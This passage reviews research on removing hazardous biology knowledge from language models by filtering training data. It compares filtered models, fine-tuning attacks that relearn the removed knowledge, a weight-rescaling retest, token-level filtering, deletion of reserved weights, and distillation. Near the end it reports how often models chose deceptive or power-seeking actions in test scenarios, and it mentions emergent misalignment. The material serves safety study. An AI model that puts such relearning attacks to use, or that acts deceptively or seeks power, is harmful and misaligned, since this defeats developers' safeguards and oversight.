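The filter took little compute partly because it was crude. On a labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In real web text, where hazardous documents are much rarer than in the test set, the harmless share was probably higher. When the researchers set the classifier to remove only documents it rated more likely hazardous than not, it removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed. If those ratings are right, about eight in nine of the documents the strong filter removed were harmless. The researchers erred on the side of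 removing too much, and they expect better classifiers to remove fewer harmless documents.

### What the filtered models lost

The figures below are accuracy in percent.

| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, choosing among four answers | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers not listed | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
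| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| How a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

Averaged over the four general tests, the strong filter lowered the score by half a point and the weak filter raised it by 1.8 points. Almost all of that gain comes from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Removing virology papers is unlikely to improve that skill, so the gain probably reflects chance differences between training runs, which can be several points. With one run per filter, the results can rule out a large loss of capability but not a loss of one or two points.

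The two biology rows leave out some WMDP questions that a model can answer well without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full set, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. The first row uses only the other 868. For the second, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer on its own, which makes guessing strategies harder to use. The filtered models scored about 25% on that test, as expected from chance.

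A loss in neighbouring subjects would be hard to see in these figures. The researchers also split MMLU into a part with no biology and a part with high-school and college biology. Neither part includes virology or medical genetics, which overlap too much with the material the filter targets. Both subjects would matter to staff on a hospital's infectious disease ward, but they are only two of the 57 in the overall MMLU score. If a model lost 20 points in both, and every subject counted equally, its overall score would fall by 0.7 points.

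The models were also weak. The unfiltered model scores 52.8% on the full set of hazardous biology questions, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the filter had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a current open-weight model.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

To test resistance, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP collection of 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. They did four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. Each run went through the collection twice, covering 305 million tokens in about 10,000 steps. The longest run in the ten earlier papers they compared had 3,000 steps.

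The filtered models resisted attacks better than the unfiltered model and the circuit-breaking models in every comparison except one, in which the attack disturbed the models' activations while they answered multiple-choice questions. That attack failed when the answers were not listed, so it may have taught the models to guess better. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, so adapting one for a harmless purpose probably won't restore the knowledge.

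*Deep Ignorance* makes only modest claims about the 10,000 steps. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end GPUs, and the researchers think good training data may be harder to get than the computing time. They note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, though much of that paid experts to write and check the questions, which a remover wouldn't need.

Filtering should have almost no removal penalty, because nothing in the method damages the model when someone fine-tunes it on hazardous papers. A person who obtains the papers and the compute should end up with a model that has the same general abilities plus some of the missing knowledge. For the same reason, the model remains trainable, so the infectious disease ward could use its own records to teach the model what the ward needs.

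### Dangerous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, because circuit breaking interferes with how the model processes such text, whatever its source. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract along with the questions.

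How much this matters depends on the user. *Deep Ignorance* points out that someone who can give the model the right paper already has the paper, so the model may add little. That seems less reassuring when a model can search the web and combine many papers by itself. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search for technical answers better than non-experts, so a model trained without this knowledge may search badly too, but they knew of no test of this in large models.

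### The October 2026 retest

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strongly filtered 6.9-billion-weight model and its unfiltered twin on 1,172 of the WMDP biology questions, in one pass of 293 steps, and kept another 100 questions for testing. They also repeated the training after rescaling each model's weights without changing its outputs. They chose a rescaling that speeds up learning for the filtered model and one that slows it down for the unfiltered model. The table gives averages over three runs.

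| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. After the rescaling, it matched the unfiltered model on the training questions. When the unfiltered model was rescaled the other way, it learned more slowly than the filtered one. The rescaling takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no extra data. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the resistance results reported in *Deep Ignorance* are "simply artifacts of the parameterization".

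The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. It rescaled the filtered model to learn faster, but not the unfiltered one. The paper's own theory implies that a fair comparison uses the fastest version of each, since an attacker can choose the scaling. Rescaling might have helped the unfiltered model just as much, and the gap would then have reopened.

The rescaled filtered model was still 6 points behind on the held-out questions, which are also a better test of relearned biology than questions the model has just trained on. But with only 100 held-out questions, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points either way, and averaging the three runs does little to reduce it because they all used the same questions. The true gap could be zero or as large as the 15 points that separated the two models before rescaling.

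The retest also used different training. The models saw 1,172 short questions, whereas in the original they saw 305 million tokens of scientific papers over about 34 times as many steps. One pass through a set of quiz questions can't teach much virology, and the full set includes questions a model can answer by recognising patterns in the choices. The filtered model's raw score of 45.3% on held-out questions is about what it would get by always choosing the longest answer. The retest may mostly have measured how fast each model learned to take the test.

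Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training. They do show that a step count measured on the released weights can understate how fast a model learns, because an attacker can rescale the weights first. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* has the same weakness. A test that settled the matter would fine-tune the fastest-learning version of each model on the original papers, for the original length of time, and score each one on several hundred questions that are hard to guess.

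### Why having no information guarantees nothing about speed

The same paper gives a mathematical reason for caution. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. Rosati and colleagues construct a model that holds no information about a task by this measure, yet learns the task in one step. The model has a single weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the right answer is X, and the model outputs a × X.

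If a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

½(a − 1)²,

which has a slope of −1 at a = 0. A single training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers perfectly.

Adding a second weight can prevent the model from learning. Suppose the output is a × b × X. If a = 0 and b = 1, the output is always 0, and one training step is again enough to learn the task. If both weights are 0, the output is the same, but the slope is zero for both weights, so training never changes them. Neither version holds any information about the task, so a developer cannot prove that a model will resist fine-tuning just by showing that it lacks the information.

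This example is easy to learn because the input already contains the answer and the model only has to pass it on. Much of hazardous biology consists of separate facts that nobody can work out from a question. The proof limits what a developer can promise about the number of steps, but a model that lacks those facts still needs data that contain them, however fast it trains. Data filtering probably protects best in that sense, which fits the finding that Wikipedia text did not help the filtered models.

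Skills that follow from general knowledge are closer to the one-weight model. Rosati and colleagues also tested how quickly versions of BERT-Tiny learned to sort news articles by topic. A version that had never trained on the task learned it in about 75 steps. A version that had trained on it and then unlearned it took about 250, and a network with random weights took more than 1,000. The versions differed in how good they were at other things, so the comparison is loose. But leaving the task out of training gave little protection when the task mostly required ordinary language ability.

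### Knowledge, attitudes and skills

Casper and colleagues conclude from several projects that filtering seems to work best on whole technical fields. Filtering out all the text on a scientific or engineering domain gave durable results, but filtering for narrow scientific topics or for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, did not. An attempt to filter the training data of OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, perhaps because of how the company implemented it, but outsiders can't easily tell because developers seldom publish how much they filtered.

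*Deep Ignorance* tests whether filtering training data can make a model's refusals durable. It fine-tunes two existing chat models with 1.7 billion weights, one of them trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, on 3,900 harmful questions and answers. The filtered model resisted the fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was much easier to get harmful answers from it by putting examples of such answers in the prompt. The paper's explanation is that a fact about a pathogen appears in few documents, so a filter can catch nearly all of them, whereas a willingness to help with something harmful requires no particular fact and can come from almost any text. So a developer can't produce durable refusals by filtering.

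Cybersecurity is as difficult a case for filtering as for unlearning, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can limit dangerous cyber skills without harming useful ones. The difficulty is partly the same entanglement as in the argument about shared computation, but here it is in the training data, where the same documents teach both the dangerous ability and the useful one.

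Filtering mistakes are also expensive to correct. A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something or removed too much, and may then have to train the model again. Casper and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, so they might need stricter filters.

### Filtering single tokens

A finer filter should discard less harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, classify individual tokens and filter out only the flagged ones, keeping the rest of the document. They cite GPT-2, which learned basic French from sentences quoted in its English training documents. A filter for whole documents would have had to discard a lot of English to prevent that.

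One study used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, because the researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Its token filtering either lets the model read medical tokens without learning to predict them or replaces those tokens with a blank marker. Across a range of filter strengths, token filtering damaged biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

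They express the loss as a slowdown in compute. A slowdown of 30 means that the filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens with blanks gave more than 7,000. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which eases the worry that larger models need stricter filters. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, because their largest model is about 30 times the size of their smallest and so used only roughly 900 times the training compute.

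The slowdown also doesn't measure how hard it is to undo the filtering, because someone trying to do so starts from the finished model rather than from scratch. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was 10 times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method. The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss on the other subjects. They also responded better than unfiltered models to refusal training on medical questions, so a developer who filters out a subject can still teach the model to decline questions about it.

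### Confining knowledge to weights that the developer deletes

Filters make mistakes, and a few missed documents can teach a model a good deal. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, train on all the text but steer the dangerous knowledge into weights that they later delete:

1. Reserve a small share of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. When a training document clearly belongs to that subject, update only the reserved weights.
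3. When a document clearly belongs elsewhere, switch the reserved weights off, so that the model learns to work without them.
4. When the label is uncertain, train all the weights as usual.
5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero.

This procedure is the opposite of what the argument about shared computation supports. The developer makes the dangerous knowledge as separable as possible, then removes it before anyone else has the model.

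The method tolerates labelling errors because unlabelled documents on the unwanted subject turned out to change mainly the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small bilingual model while deliberately mislabelling some of the Spanish text. With ordinary filtering, a small amount of missed Spanish restored much of the model's ability in the language. The ability returned more gradually with the reserved weights, but the model's English was slightly worse than with filtering.

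In a more realistic test, they removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed learning of everything else by 6%, measured in compute. It preserved more general knowledge than filtering for the same loss of biology. They then fine-tuned each model on biology text until it predicted such text as well as a normal model:

| Method | Tokens of biology text needed |
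|---|---|
| Unlearning a finished model (RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
| Reserved weights, then deletion | 92 million |

The method matched the strictest filter, which had to discard material on medicine and chemistry to achieve that result. The model is very small by current standards, and these results include no independent test of the method.

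### Unlearning followed by distillation

Distillation trains one model to reproduce another's outputs. In 2025, Bruce W. Lee and others combined it with unlearning. An unlearned model may still hold the dangerous knowledge in its weights, but the knowledge no longer appears in its outputs. A new network that learns only from those outputs should not acquire that knowledge.

Rathi and Radford report that a model trained from scratch in this way can match one trained only on harmless data. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the experiments went up to 500 million weights and 500 steps of hostile fine-tuning, so there is much less evidence for this method than for filtering. The method spares the developer from sorting the original data but requires training a second model from scratch, which is a heavy burden for a leading model.

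### Adding text instead of removing it

Adding suitable text to the training data might produce good attitudes, which filtering can't do. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote millions of synthetic documents in which AI systems face a high-stakes choice and behave well. These documents made up about 1% of the training data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them deceptive or power-seeking. A normally trained base model chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the data lowered this to 31%, and adding the synthetic documents lowered it to 9%.

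The difference remained after the usual fine-tuning into a chat model. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, models trained with the synthetic documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for models trained without them. The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when in training the documents appeared. The version trained on them throughout lost 11 points on each of two reasoning tests.

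Tice and colleagues also report that the effect persisted when they trained the models further on harmless material, but they did not test whether it withstands deliberate attempts to remove it. Their closest test was of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples starts to behave badly in general. Their synthetic documents did not prevent this.
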